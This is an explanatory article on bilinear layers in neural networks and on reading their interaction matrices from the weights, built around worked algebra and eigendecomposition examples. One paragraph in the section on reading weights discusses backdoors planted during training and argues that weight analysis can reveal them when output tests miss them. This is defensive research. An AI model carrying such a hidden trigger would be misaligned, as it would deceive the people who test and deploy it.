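# Bilinear layers and polynomial networks: reading mechanisms from the weights

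## Why the weights of an ordinary MLP are hard to read

A bilinear layer in a neural network passes its input through two separate linear maps and multiplies the results entry by entry, with no other nonlinear function. Each output is therefore a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, and anyone with the weights can compute its coefficients. Polynomial networks are the wider family of networks whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. These architectures interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer trained networks into parts and algorithms that people can understand. A bilinear layer can replace an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose weights are much harder to interpret. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer language model, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

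### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers carry information between positions, so the vector at a pronoun can pick up information from an earlier noun. They alternate with MLP layers, which work on each position separately. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each token thus has its own direction in the residual stream, and its score rises as the vector points further along that direction.

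An ordinary MLP layer computes Pσ(Wx). The matrix W maps the input x to a longer vector, whose entries are the layer's neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, and P maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which sets negative numbers to zero. Without σ, the layer would only multiply x by the single matrix PW.

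Much of the mathematical work on transformers leaves out MLPs because of the same σ. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published an algebraic framework that breaks a small transformer into separate paths from input to output. The framework led to the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, but it covered only models made of attention layers. Sharkey considers this restriction one of the framework's biggest shortcomings, and he wrote his note partly to remove it.

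### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

To understand a layer, one needs to know what its input and output vectors represent. Researchers usually work from the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations (the vectors a network computes while it runs), and they call these directions features. For instance, one direction might represent negative sentiment, and the length of the activation along it might represent how strongly the text expresses that sentiment.

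Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. This is possible if the features' directions are not all at right angles. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. This works as long as few features are active at once. Superposition also means that a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons is a poor description of the network's parts. Some researchers suspect that the number of features could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Sharkey noted that nobody had observed this, but hoped that in that case one could study the rules by which a layer builds features instead of listing every feature, much as a programmer can understand a program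 from its code without listing every possible run.

The standard tool for finding features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a sum of directions weighted by those numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many directions at once. Each decoder direction is a candidate feature, which a person or another model labels by looking at the text on which it is most active. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input and so serves as a sparser replacement for the layer.

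Researchers have learned a good deal from SAEs about what models represent. However, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that a dictionary of features describes which features are present but doesn't show how the layer formed them or what they do later in the model. Answering those questions requires examining the weights.

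### What a ReLU does to two inputs

Take a single neuron with two inputs, each with weight 1:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. If x₂ is −3, the same change in x₁ moves the sum from −2 to −1, and the output stays at 0. The weight on x₁ is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from that weight alone whether changing x₁ will affect the output.

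In the product x₁x₂, the effect of one input also depends on the other, but in a simple, fixed way. Raising x₁ by one always adds exactly x₂ to the output. A square behaves the same way, since (x₁ + x₂)² expands to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², where each pair of inputs has a fixed coefficient (1, 2 and 1).

The difference grows when a third input is added. One can measure how strongly inputs 1 and 2 interact by taking the effect of raising both from 0 to 1 and subtracting the effects of raising each alone. The table shows this interaction for a ReLU and for a square at three values of x₃.

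| x₃ | Interaction of inputs 1 and 2 in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | Interaction of inputs 1 and 2 in (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 |

With a ReLU, a third input can determine whether two inputs interact, and in a real layer the interaction would depend on hundreds of other inputs. Sharkey calls such a layer "fully nonlinear" because no sum over pairs of inputs reproduces it. A bilinear layer is "additively pairwise nonlinear" in his terms, so one can study each pair separately and add up the results.

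He also gives a general form of the argument, based on the ratio of each neuron's value after σ to its value before σ. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the layer acts as a linear map with some of its rows deleted. Explaining the output then means explaining which rows remain, but in general the only way to find out is to run the layer, which is the computation we wanted to explain. In a bilinear layer, the corresponding ratio is a linear function of the input, and we can write that function down before running the layer.

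A second difficulty is that σ acts on neurons one at a time. This makes the neurons a privileged set of coordinates, as Pearce, Dooms and Rigg observe in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), and one cannot rewrite the layer in terms of features that are mixtures of neurons. A quadratic function has no such preferred axes. If the input is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are feature directions and a₁ and a₂ their strengths, the output is a quadratic in a₁ and a₂ with fixed coefficients.

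Some trained ReLU layers may still be readable. Researchers have worked out the complete algorithm of some small networks trained on mathematical problems, and parts of larger networks may nearly split into independent pieces. But researchers lack a general procedure that starts from the weights and is guaranteed to work.

### Eigenvectors, eigenvalues and rank

Fixed coefficients can still be hard to read when there are many of them. A quadratic function of 512 inputs has 131,328, one for each pair of different inputs and one for the square of each input. We can summarise them with linear algebra.

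Leaving aside constant and linear terms, one can write any quadratic function as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Its diagonal holds the coefficients of the squares, and each off-diagonal entry holds half the coefficient of a product. An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q only stretches or flips, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. The simplest case is a diagonal matrix:

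Q = [ 3  0 ; 0  −0.1 ], so xᵀQx = 3x₁² − 0.1x₂²

The eigenvectors are the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and −0.1. The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, so this matrix has rank two. Because the second eigenvalue is small, the rank-one function 3x₁² is a good approximation, with an error of at most 0.1 for any input of length 1 or less.

Any real symmetric matrix becomes diagonal after a change of axes, because the spectral theorem guarantees a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues. For example, the square (x₁ + x₂)² corresponds to a matrix of four ones. It has one eigenvector along (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2 and another along (1, −1) with eigenvalue 0, so the matrix has rank one and the function depends only on how far the input extends along (1, 1). If a layer with 512 inputs has a few large eigenvalues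 for some output and the rest are near zero, a reader needs to look at only a few directions to understand that output.

### Reading activations and reading weights

Activation-based interpretability methods, such as SAEs and transcoders, run a model on a set of inputs, record its internal activations and look for structure in them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) say that approximating layers this way generally means fitting simple functions to the transitions between activations at different layers. They credit these methods with large advances, but object that the fitted functions have a different form from the network's own, so it is hard to relate the explanation back to the parameters that do the computing. This makes it difficult to work out which parameters to edit to change a behaviour, or to predict what the model will do on inputs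 unlike those studied.

Weight-based interpretability tries to explain a network's parameters directly. Its main promise is to make claims that aren't limited to a sample of inputs. A finding from activations holds for the sampled inputs, and for other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the sample. The standard worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that only a particular trigger sets off. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing outputs on ordinary inputs will fail to detect backdoors, because attackers design them to escape such tests. A backdoor's effect on the weights is present even when no one supplies the trigger.

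The error bound in the 2×2 example needed no test set and covers every input up to a given length. In the discussion of their bilinear MLP paper, Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could plausibly prove similar bounds on a layer's output by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out. Such a bound may be too loose to be useful, because it has to allow for the worst input and not just the inputs a model receives in practice.

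It is debatable whether claims about all inputs are desirable. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats the faithfulness of an explanation as relative to a data distribution and to the interpreter's purposes. On that view, much of an analysis that weights every direction of the input space equally may concern inputs that never occur. But covering all inputs is useful for studying backdoors and other rare behaviour, which a sample of data may miss.

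In practice the two approaches are combined. The unembedding supplies the output directions in a shallow model, but for layers deep inside a language model, Pearce and colleagues take them from SAEs and name those features by looking at the text that activates them most. The connection from input features to an output feature can be calculated exactly from the weights, but the SAE features themselves depend on a dataset.

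Weight-based work does not require a bilinear layer either. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of an ordinary four-layer language model, with 67 million parameters, into sums of rank-one pieces. They train the pieces so that a few are enough to preserve the model's behaviour on any input, even when an adversary chooses how much of each of the others to remove. The method works on existing architectures, but it needs data to determine how to split the weights. With bilinear layers, developers must change the architecture, but the coefficients can then be derived from the weights by algebra alone.

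### How the work developed

Bilinear layers are older than their use in interpretability. Sharkey traces them to language models by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton in 2007 and to work by Yann Dauphin and colleagues in 2016, and Noam Shazeer tested them inside transformers in 2020. Sharkey's note of May 2023 was purely theoretical. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg put the idea into practice in *Weight-based Decomposition* in June 2024. With José Oramas and Sharkey, they expanded that work into the paper on bilinear MLPs that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Research then moved from single layers to whole networks. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stacked bilinear layers and analysed the stack as a tensor network, a large array of coefficients expressed through smaller linked ones. Later that year, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear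 Autoencoders* applied quadratic functions to autoencoders, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) followed it up. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of 500 million parameters to test how well such architectures perform, while Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues devised a way to compare entire networks by their weights. The field remains small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, counts three substantive works on interpretability and ranks the subject as the least developed it covers after tokenization. Much of the evidence also comes from one circle of collaborators. Dooms, for example, worked on both of Pearce's papers, the one about stacked layers and the one about comparing networks.

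## The bilinear layer and its interaction matrices

A bilinear layer has three weight matrices. W and V each map the input x to a longer vector, the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and P maps the product to the output:

f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and the entries of the product are the layer's hidden units. In a six-layer language model that Pearce and colleagues trained on simple short stories, each bilinear layer has 2,048 hidden units, and its input and output each have 512 entries.

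### From a hidden unit to an interaction matrix

Let w and v be the rows of W and V that belong to one hidden unit. The unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of inputs:

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x

Here w vᵀ is the outer product of the two rows, a square matrix with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. That entry is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. The simplest example has two inputs, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The unit then computes x₁x₂, and its matrix is

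w vᵀ = [ 0  1 ; 0  0 ]

Every hidden unit has a matrix of this kind, and stacking them gives an array with three indices, one for the unit and two for the pair of inputs. Sharkey derived this array in his 2023 note by matching the two sides of the equation index by index. Since P only adds up hidden units with fixed weights, we can fold it in as well:

Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ Wₐᵢ Vₐⱼ

For every input x, output k of the layer is exactly the sum of Bₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j, where B is the bilinear tensor.

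The quantity to explain is usually a direction in the output space, such as the unembedding of a class, and not a single output coordinate. For an output direction u, we multiply the slice of B for each output k by uₖ and add up the slices, an operation known as contracting B with u. This leaves one matrix:

M = Σₖ uₖBₖ = Wᵀ diag(Pᵀu) V

The entries of Pᵀu are the weights of the hidden units along u, and diag places them on the diagonal of a matrix whose other entries are zero. The layer's output along u is xᵀMx. The right-hand form gives M directly from the weights, without storing B.

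### Why only the symmetric part matters

In the example, the coefficient of x₁x₂ sits in the upper right corner of the matrix. Moving it to the lower left would give the same function, because x₁x₂ = x₂x₁. To remove this ambiguity, we split M into two parts:

M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ)

The first part is symmetric. The second, A, is antisymmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, and therefore

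xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

Only zero equals its own negative, so A contributes nothing for any x. We can drop it and define the interaction matrix as Q = ½(M + Mᵀ). For the product x₁x₂ this gives

Q = [ 0  ½ ; ½  0 ]

The two halves add up to the original coefficient of 1. Because Q is symmetric, the spectral theorem applies to it.

The layer's outputs determine every entry of Q, so no further redundancy remains. Let q(x) be the output along u, and let eᵢ be the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then Qᵢᵢ = q(eᵢ), and Qᵢⱼ = ½(q(eᵢ + eⱼ) − q(eᵢ) − q(eⱼ)). In the example, q is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1), so the off-diagonal entry is ½. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues rely on the corresponding result for polynomials of any degree.

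### The weights as a CP decomposition

The formula for B is a CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of products of vectors, with one vector per index. Each hidden unit supplies one term, made of its column of P, its row of W and its row of V. The smallest number of terms that can reproduce a tensor is its CP rank, so the number of hidden units is an upper limit on the CP rank of B. Finding a tensor's CP rank is NP-hard, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every tensor. Training a bilinear layer already produces a decomposition of B, although it may not be the one with the fewest terms.

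The decomposition also takes much less space than the tensor. The table gives the sizes for the layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units.

| Object | Calculation | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| W, V and P | 3 × 2,048 × 512 | 3,145,728 |
| B without symmetrisation | 512 × 512 × 512 | 134,217,728 |
| Free entries of a symmetric B | 512 × 131,328 | 67,239,936 |

A symmetric tensor of this size has about 21 times as many free entries as the layer has weights, so the layer cannot represent most sets of 512 quadratic functions. It can represent any single one, because the quadratic function of a symmetric 512 × 512 matrix is a weighted sum of at most 512 squares, one per eigenvector, and the layer has four times as many hidden units. The restriction arises because the outputs share those units. If a trained layer of this shape has a low-rank Q, the number of hidden units did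 not force that result.

*Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) states that the CP decomposition of a tensor with three or more indices is unique under mild conditions, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within each. When the decomposition is unique, the hidden units would be the natural parts of the tensor. A matrix factorisation XY does not have this property, because one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors.

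Joseph Kruskal's condition, the best known of this kind, does not cover the layer in the table. The k-rank of a set of vectors is the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. For a sum of R terms, Kruskal's condition requires the k-ranks of the three sets of vectors to add up to at least 2R + 2. Vectors with 512 entries have a k-rank of at most 512, so the total can't exceed 1,536, but 2,048 terms require 4,098. At these widths, the condition can hold for at most 767 hidden units. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the decomposition could still be unique.

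Even if B had a unique decomposition, the layer's function would not determine it, because the function depends only on the symmetric part of B. Symmetrising one unit's matrix gives ½(w vᵀ + v wᵀ), which has rank two unless w and v are parallel, so one rank-one term becomes two. *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (2025) describes an alternative decomposition in which every term has the same symmetry as the whole tensor. For a bilinear layer, each such term would use the same vector for both inputs.

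### What a layer without biases can compute

Every term in the output contains two factors from the input. Doubling the input therefore quadruples the output, whereas it would only double the output of a ReLU layer without biases. Reversing the sign of the whole input does not change the output, and a zero input gives a zero output.

Products are well suited to logical tests on pairs of features. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the following formulas are exact.

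| Test | Formula | Possible without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AND (both present) | x₁x₂ | Yes |
| XOR (exactly one present) | (x₁ − x₂)² | Yes |
| OR (at least one present) | x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂ | Yes |
| NOR (neither present) | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | No |

There are sixteen possible tests on two features that can each be present or absent. A bias-free layer can compute only the eight that return 0 when both features are absent, because its output is always 0 when its input is 0. In image models, Pearce and colleagues observed a looser version of the XOR test. A squared term (v·x)² is large when an image overlaps strongly with either the positive or the negative part of v, but the two overlaps cancel when the image matches both.

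The product x₁x₂ matches logical AND less exactly when the inputs are graded. It is 4 when both inputs are 2, but only 1 when one input is 4 and the other is ¼. It is also 1 when both inputs are −1. The unit works as an AND test only if the features are nonnegative and have comparable strengths.

A bilinear layer also lacks thresholds and saturation. As the input moves along any straight line, each output follows a parabola or a straight line, so it can't stay at zero up to some point and then rise, as a ReLU does, or rise and then level off. This limits how well the layer can remove interference between features in superposition. If three features are spaced 120 degrees apart, the active one produces an unwanted reading of −0.5 on each of the other two, which a ReLU sets to zero. Squaring the reading reduces the interference to 0.25, compared with 1 for the active feature, but doesn't eliminate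 it.

### Biases

Biases add constants to the two branches before the multiplication. Multiplying out the brackets again gives

(Wx + b₁) ⊙ (Vx + b₂) = (Wx ⊙ Vx) + (b₂ ⊙ Wx + b₁ ⊙ Vx) + b₁ ⊙ b₂

Pearce and colleagues call the three parts the interaction, linear and constant terms. In an ordinary layer, a bias only adds a constant before the activation function. Here each bias also multiplies the other branch, which produces the linear term. With biases of 3 and 2, for instance, the product x₁x₂ becomes

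(x₁ + 3)(x₂ + 2) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 6

We can keep the matrix form by appending a constant 1 to the input, giving x′ = (x, 1), and appending each bias to its own matrix as an extra column, giving W′ = [W, b₁] and V′ = [V, b₂]. The formula in the ICLR paper appends b₂ to both matrices, which would turn the example into (x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 2). This is evidently a misprint, since Pearce and colleagues gave each matrix its own bias in their earlier workshop paper.

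The interaction matrix gains one row and one column:

Q′ = [ Q  ½ℓ ; ½ℓᵀ  c ], so x′ᵀQ′x′ = xᵀQx + ℓ·x + c

The upper left block of Q′ is the original Q. In the example, ℓ is (2, 3) and c is 6. The methods for analysing Q also apply to Q′, but they can mix the constant with the real inputs.

Biases matter most when a task depends on a threshold. Pearce and colleagues encountered this with a puzzle that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023. The network has to decide whether an image of a handwritten digit is similar to either a particular image of a 1 or that image with light and dark reversed, so it must compare a similarity score with a threshold. A bias-free layer makes the same decision for x and 2x, because scaling the input never changes the sign of xᵀQx. The model did much better with biases, and it learned a negative constant, as expected when the score has to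 exceed a threshold.

Pearce and colleagues report that without biases, the model learned "quadratic invariances" that generalised poorly. They don't define the term, but it presumably refers to quadratic functions that are almost constant on the training data and can therefore replace the missing biases. One candidate is the squared length of the input, ‖x‖². If all training images had about the same length, a multiple of ‖x‖² would act as a nearly fixed threshold for them, but the threshold would change for a brighter or fainter image.

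In some toy tasks, the input already contains an exact constant. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with biases to add two numbers modulo 113. Each number is encoded as a one-hot vector of 113 entries, which always sum to 1. Adding a bias b to a hidden unit is therefore the same as adding b to each of its 113 weights for the first number, so the biases do not let the layer express any additional functions on valid inputs.

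Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out biases did no harm on real tasks, and most of their models have none. They also warn that training may not make good use of biases when they are included. In their experience, trained models often rely on quadratic invariances even when a learned constant is available.

Sharkey proposed a different use for a bias. If one branch is 1 + Wx and training keeps Wx small, the hidden units are Vx plus a small correction, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). A penalty on the size of Wx would then control how far the layer differs from a linear map. He suggested using the penalty to test how much a network's performance depends on superposition, but did not run the experiment.

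### Related functions and layers

The word "bilinear" can be misleading. In mathematics, a bilinear function has two separate inputs and is linear in each while the other stays fixed. *Tensor Decomposition Networks for Fast Machine Learning Interatomic Potential Computations* (2025) proves that any such function that respects rotations has the form P((Wx) ⊙ (Vy)), given enough hidden units. A bilinear layer uses the same vector x for both inputs, so it is quadratic in x. The antisymmetric part of the tensor matters only when the inputs differ. For example, x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is bilinear, but it is zero when y = x.

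If W and V are equal, each hidden unit computes a square, (w·x)², and the layer is an ordinary MLP with squaring as its activation function. One squared unit can't compute x₁x₂, since a square is never negative. But two can do so together, because any product is a difference of squares:

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

A squared layer with twice as many hidden units can therefore reproduce any bilinear layer exactly. At the sizes in the table above, it would need 4.2 million weights instead of 3.1 million. It also gives a decomposition in which each term uses the same vector for both inputs.

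Gated linear units keep the product but pass one branch through a nonlinear function, the gate. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared the following versions, written here without biases.

| Layer | Hidden units |
|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid(Wx) ⊙ Vx |
| ReGLU | ReLU(Wx) ⊙ Vx |
| GEGLU | GELU(Wx) ⊙ Vx |
| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx |
| Bilinear | Wx ⊙ Vx |

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, while GELU and Swish are smooth functions similar to the ReLU. Each of the five layers has three weight matrices, compared with two in an ordinary MLP. To keep the number of weights the same, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048.

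If the gate is nonlinear, no fixed tensor B describes the layer. The ReGLU comes closest to having one, because each of its hidden units equals the bilinear product when w·x is positive and zero otherwise. The layer is therefore quadratic within each region of input space where the same units are on. But which units are on depends on the input, which also makes ordinary ReLU layers hard to read.

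### Weight changes that leave the function unchanged

Different weights can produce the same bilinear layer. The layer stays the same if we reorder the hidden units, as long as the rows of W and V and the columns of P move together. It also stays the same if we multiply a hidden unit's w by any nonzero number and divide its v, or the matching column of P, by the same number. We can also swap w and v in any hidden unit, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

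Gated layers have fewer of these symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) lists two that hold for any gate, namely reordering the hidden units and rescaling the ungated branch against P. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows what happens to the others. A unit with gate σ and weighted sums a and b computes σ(a)b, so swapping a and b leaves it unchanged only if σ(a)b = σ(b)a. For this to hold for all nonzero a and b, σ(z)/z must be constant, so σ must be linear.

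| Change | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale v against P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale w against v | Yes | Positive factors only | No |
| Swap w and v | Yes | No | No |

Breslow suggests that the lost symmetries may help explain why gated layers work well in practice, but offers no experiments to test this.

Other symmetries involve several hidden units or layers. Suppose two hidden units have the same column of P and compute x₁² and x₂². Their sum is the squared length of (x₁, x₂), so squaring the input's components along any other pair of perpendicular axes in that plane gives the same output. In a network with several layers, we can also change the coordinates of the vector passed between two layers and undo the change in the next layer's weights. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain, this alters the individual layers'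 tensors but not the whole network's function.

For a layer with 2,048 hidden units, swapping alone produces up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ weight settings that compute the same function. Two training runs could therefore learn the same function with matrices W that look unrelated. With the input and output coordinates fixed, the symmetrised tensor is the same for all these settings.

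## Eigendecomposition of an interaction matrix

Pearce and colleagues rewrite an interaction matrix Q in terms of its eigenvectors, which turns the layer's output along a chosen direction into a weighted sum of squares.

### From the matrix to a sum of squares

By the spectral theorem, a d × d interaction matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. We can therefore write any input as x = Σᵢ (vᵢ·x)vᵢ. Multiplying by Q stretches each piece by its eigenvalue, so Qx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)vᵢ. Taking the dot product with x then gives

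xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each term is an eigenvector activation. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and terms with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

With an arbitrary set of perpendicular axes, the output would also contain cross terms (vᵢ·x)(vⱼ·x), with coefficients 2vᵢᵀQvⱼ. These terms vanish for eigenvectors, because vᵢᵀQvⱼ = λⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) = 0. We can therefore compute one eigenvector's contribution without knowing the input's components along the others.

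The sign of an eigenvector v is arbitrary, unlike the sign of its eigenvalue, because v and −v give the same value of (v·x)² for any input x. Researchers who draw an eigenvector as an image can therefore swap the colours of its positive and negative regions without changing its meaning. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues chose the sign that made the positive region resemble the inputs with the highest activations.

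Equal eigenvalues leave more freedom in choosing the eigenvectors. For x₁² + x₂², any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid. If the eigenvalues are only nearly equal, the eigenvectors are unique, but a small change to the function can rotate them a lot. For example, 1.01x₁² + 0.99x₂² has the two axes as eigenvectors, while x₁² + x₂² + 0.02x₁x₂ has the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). These two functions differ by less than 0.02 for every input of length 1.

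### What truncation preserves

The eigendecomposition of Q takes as many numbers to specify as Q itself. The 512 perpendicular eigenvectors take 130,816 numbers and the eigenvalues take another 512, for a total of 131,328, which is the number of coefficients in Q. The description becomes shorter only when we truncate it, keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude with their eigenvectors and dropping the rest.

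By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to Q than the truncated matrix in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The squared error in this norm is the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues. For an input of length 1, the output error is at most the largest magnitude among the dropped eigenvalues.

Neither property guarantees the smallest average error in the output, even when the inputs have no preferred direction. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that for inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected product of two models' outputs equals an inner product of their weights that includes trace terms. Applied to the error matrix E of a truncated Q, the formula is

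average of (xᵀEx)² = 2‖E‖² + (tr E)²

where ‖E‖ is the Frobenius norm and tr E is the sum of E's eigenvalues. Suppose Q has eigenvalues 3, 1, 1 and −1.2, and we want to keep two of them.

| Kept | Dropped | Squared matrix error | Mean squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1.2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and −1.2 | 2.44 | 4.92 |

The first choice is ordinary truncation, but the second gives a smaller output error because the dropped terms partly cancel. Adding a constant equal to the average of the dropped terms removes the trace term from the formula. The output errors then become 4 and 4.88, and ordinary truncation is again the better choice. Real inputs are not standard Gaussian, so the effect of truncation on a trained model has to be measured. Dooms and colleagues extend truncation to stacks of layers and bound the error in the weights, but they leave a bound on the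 loss to future work.

### How a logical AND appears

When two inputs are each 0 or 1, their logical AND is the product x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has ½ in both off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvectors are the normalised sum of the inputs, (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and their normalised difference, (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The two activations are therefore ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)².

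| x₁ | x₂ | Activation of the sum | Activation of the difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An AND of two orthogonal features appears as a positive and a negative eigenvalue of equal size. The positive eigenvector alone would respond to either feature by itself, and the negative one cancels that response. A single hidden unit can compute the product of the two features, but keeping only one eigenvector would give a different function.

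The eigenvectors are also mixtures of the features. Someone looking only at the eigenvectors might conclude that the layer detects "1 plus 2" and "1 minus 2". The eigenvalues don't show that a layer computes an AND either, because ½y₁² − ½y₂² has the same eigenvalues. It is the same function in rotated coordinates, so choosing between the two descriptions requires knowing which directions represent features.

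The two eigenvalues differ in magnitude when the feature directions are not orthogonal. For two feature directions of length 1 at an angle θ, the interaction matrix for the product of their readings has nonzero eigenvalues (cos θ + 1)/2 and (cos θ − 1)/2 when the directions are not parallel. At 90 degrees these are ½ and −½, but at 60 degrees they are ¾ and −¼.

One pair of eigenvectors can also summarise several products. The function x₀x₁ + x₀x₂ + x₀x₃ + x₀x₄ has only two nonzero eigenvalues, +1 and −1. One eigenvector adds an equal mixture of the other four inputs to x₀, and the other subtracts it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split one concept into several narrow features. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of their work, suggests that eigenvectors partly solve this problem by finding what the split features have in common. Its main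 language example is a circuit that combines negation with sentiment in this way.

### Choosing an output direction

The interaction matrix Q depends linearly on the output direction u, so the matrix for the difference of two directions is the difference of their matrices. This difference matrix can be used to study why a classifier preferred one class to another, because that preference depends only on the difference between the two classes' scores. The matrix needs its own eigendecomposition, because its eigenvectors are generally not differences of the original matrices' eigenvectors.

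The choice of output direction can change which patterns the eigenvectors capture. In a one-layer language model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues first decomposed the interaction matrix for the word "swim" and mostly found grammatical patterns that would suit any verb. When they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat", the eigenvectors picked out more specific contexts, such as sentences about aquatic animals. One strong negative eigenvector responded to swimming-related contexts and lowered the score for "swim". Pearce and colleagues suspect that it cancels cruder predictions already in the residual stream.

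If no output direction is known in advance, one can find candidates in the bilinear tensor B. The procedure begins by flattening each output's symmetric slice of B into a row of d² numbers, which gives a matrix with one row per output. A singular value decomposition then writes this matrix as a sum of terms, each pairing an output direction with a row of d² numbers and a strength σ. Folding each row back into a d × d matrix gives

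B = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ Qᵢ

where ⊗ denotes the outer product. Each Qᵢ is symmetric, so it has an eigendecomposition of its own. Pearce and colleagues describe this as the simplest form of higher-order singular value decomposition.

For example, suppose a layer has two outputs, y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃² and y₂ = x₁x₂ − x₃². The strongest term has σ = √2 and output direction (1, −1)/√2. Its matrix represents x₃², which moves the two outputs in opposite directions. The second term has σ = 1 and output direction (1, 1)/√2. Its matrix represents √2·x₁x₂, which moves both outputs together, and decomposing this matrix gives the pair of positive and negative eigenvalues of an AND.

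The strength σ measures the size of the weights, not their effect on a prediction. If y₁ and y₂ are the scores of two classes, the x₁x₂ term raises both equally, so the softmax probabilities don't change. Subtracting the average slice from every slice of B beforehand removes such terms.

The flattened matrix has as many entries as B, but for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs we can find the output directions without building it. They are the eigenvectors of the 512 × 512 matrix PSPᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the strengths. Here S compares each pair of hidden units a and b:

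Sₐᵦ = ½[(wₐ·wᵦ)(vₐ·vᵦ) + (wₐ·vᵦ)(vₐ·wᵦ)]

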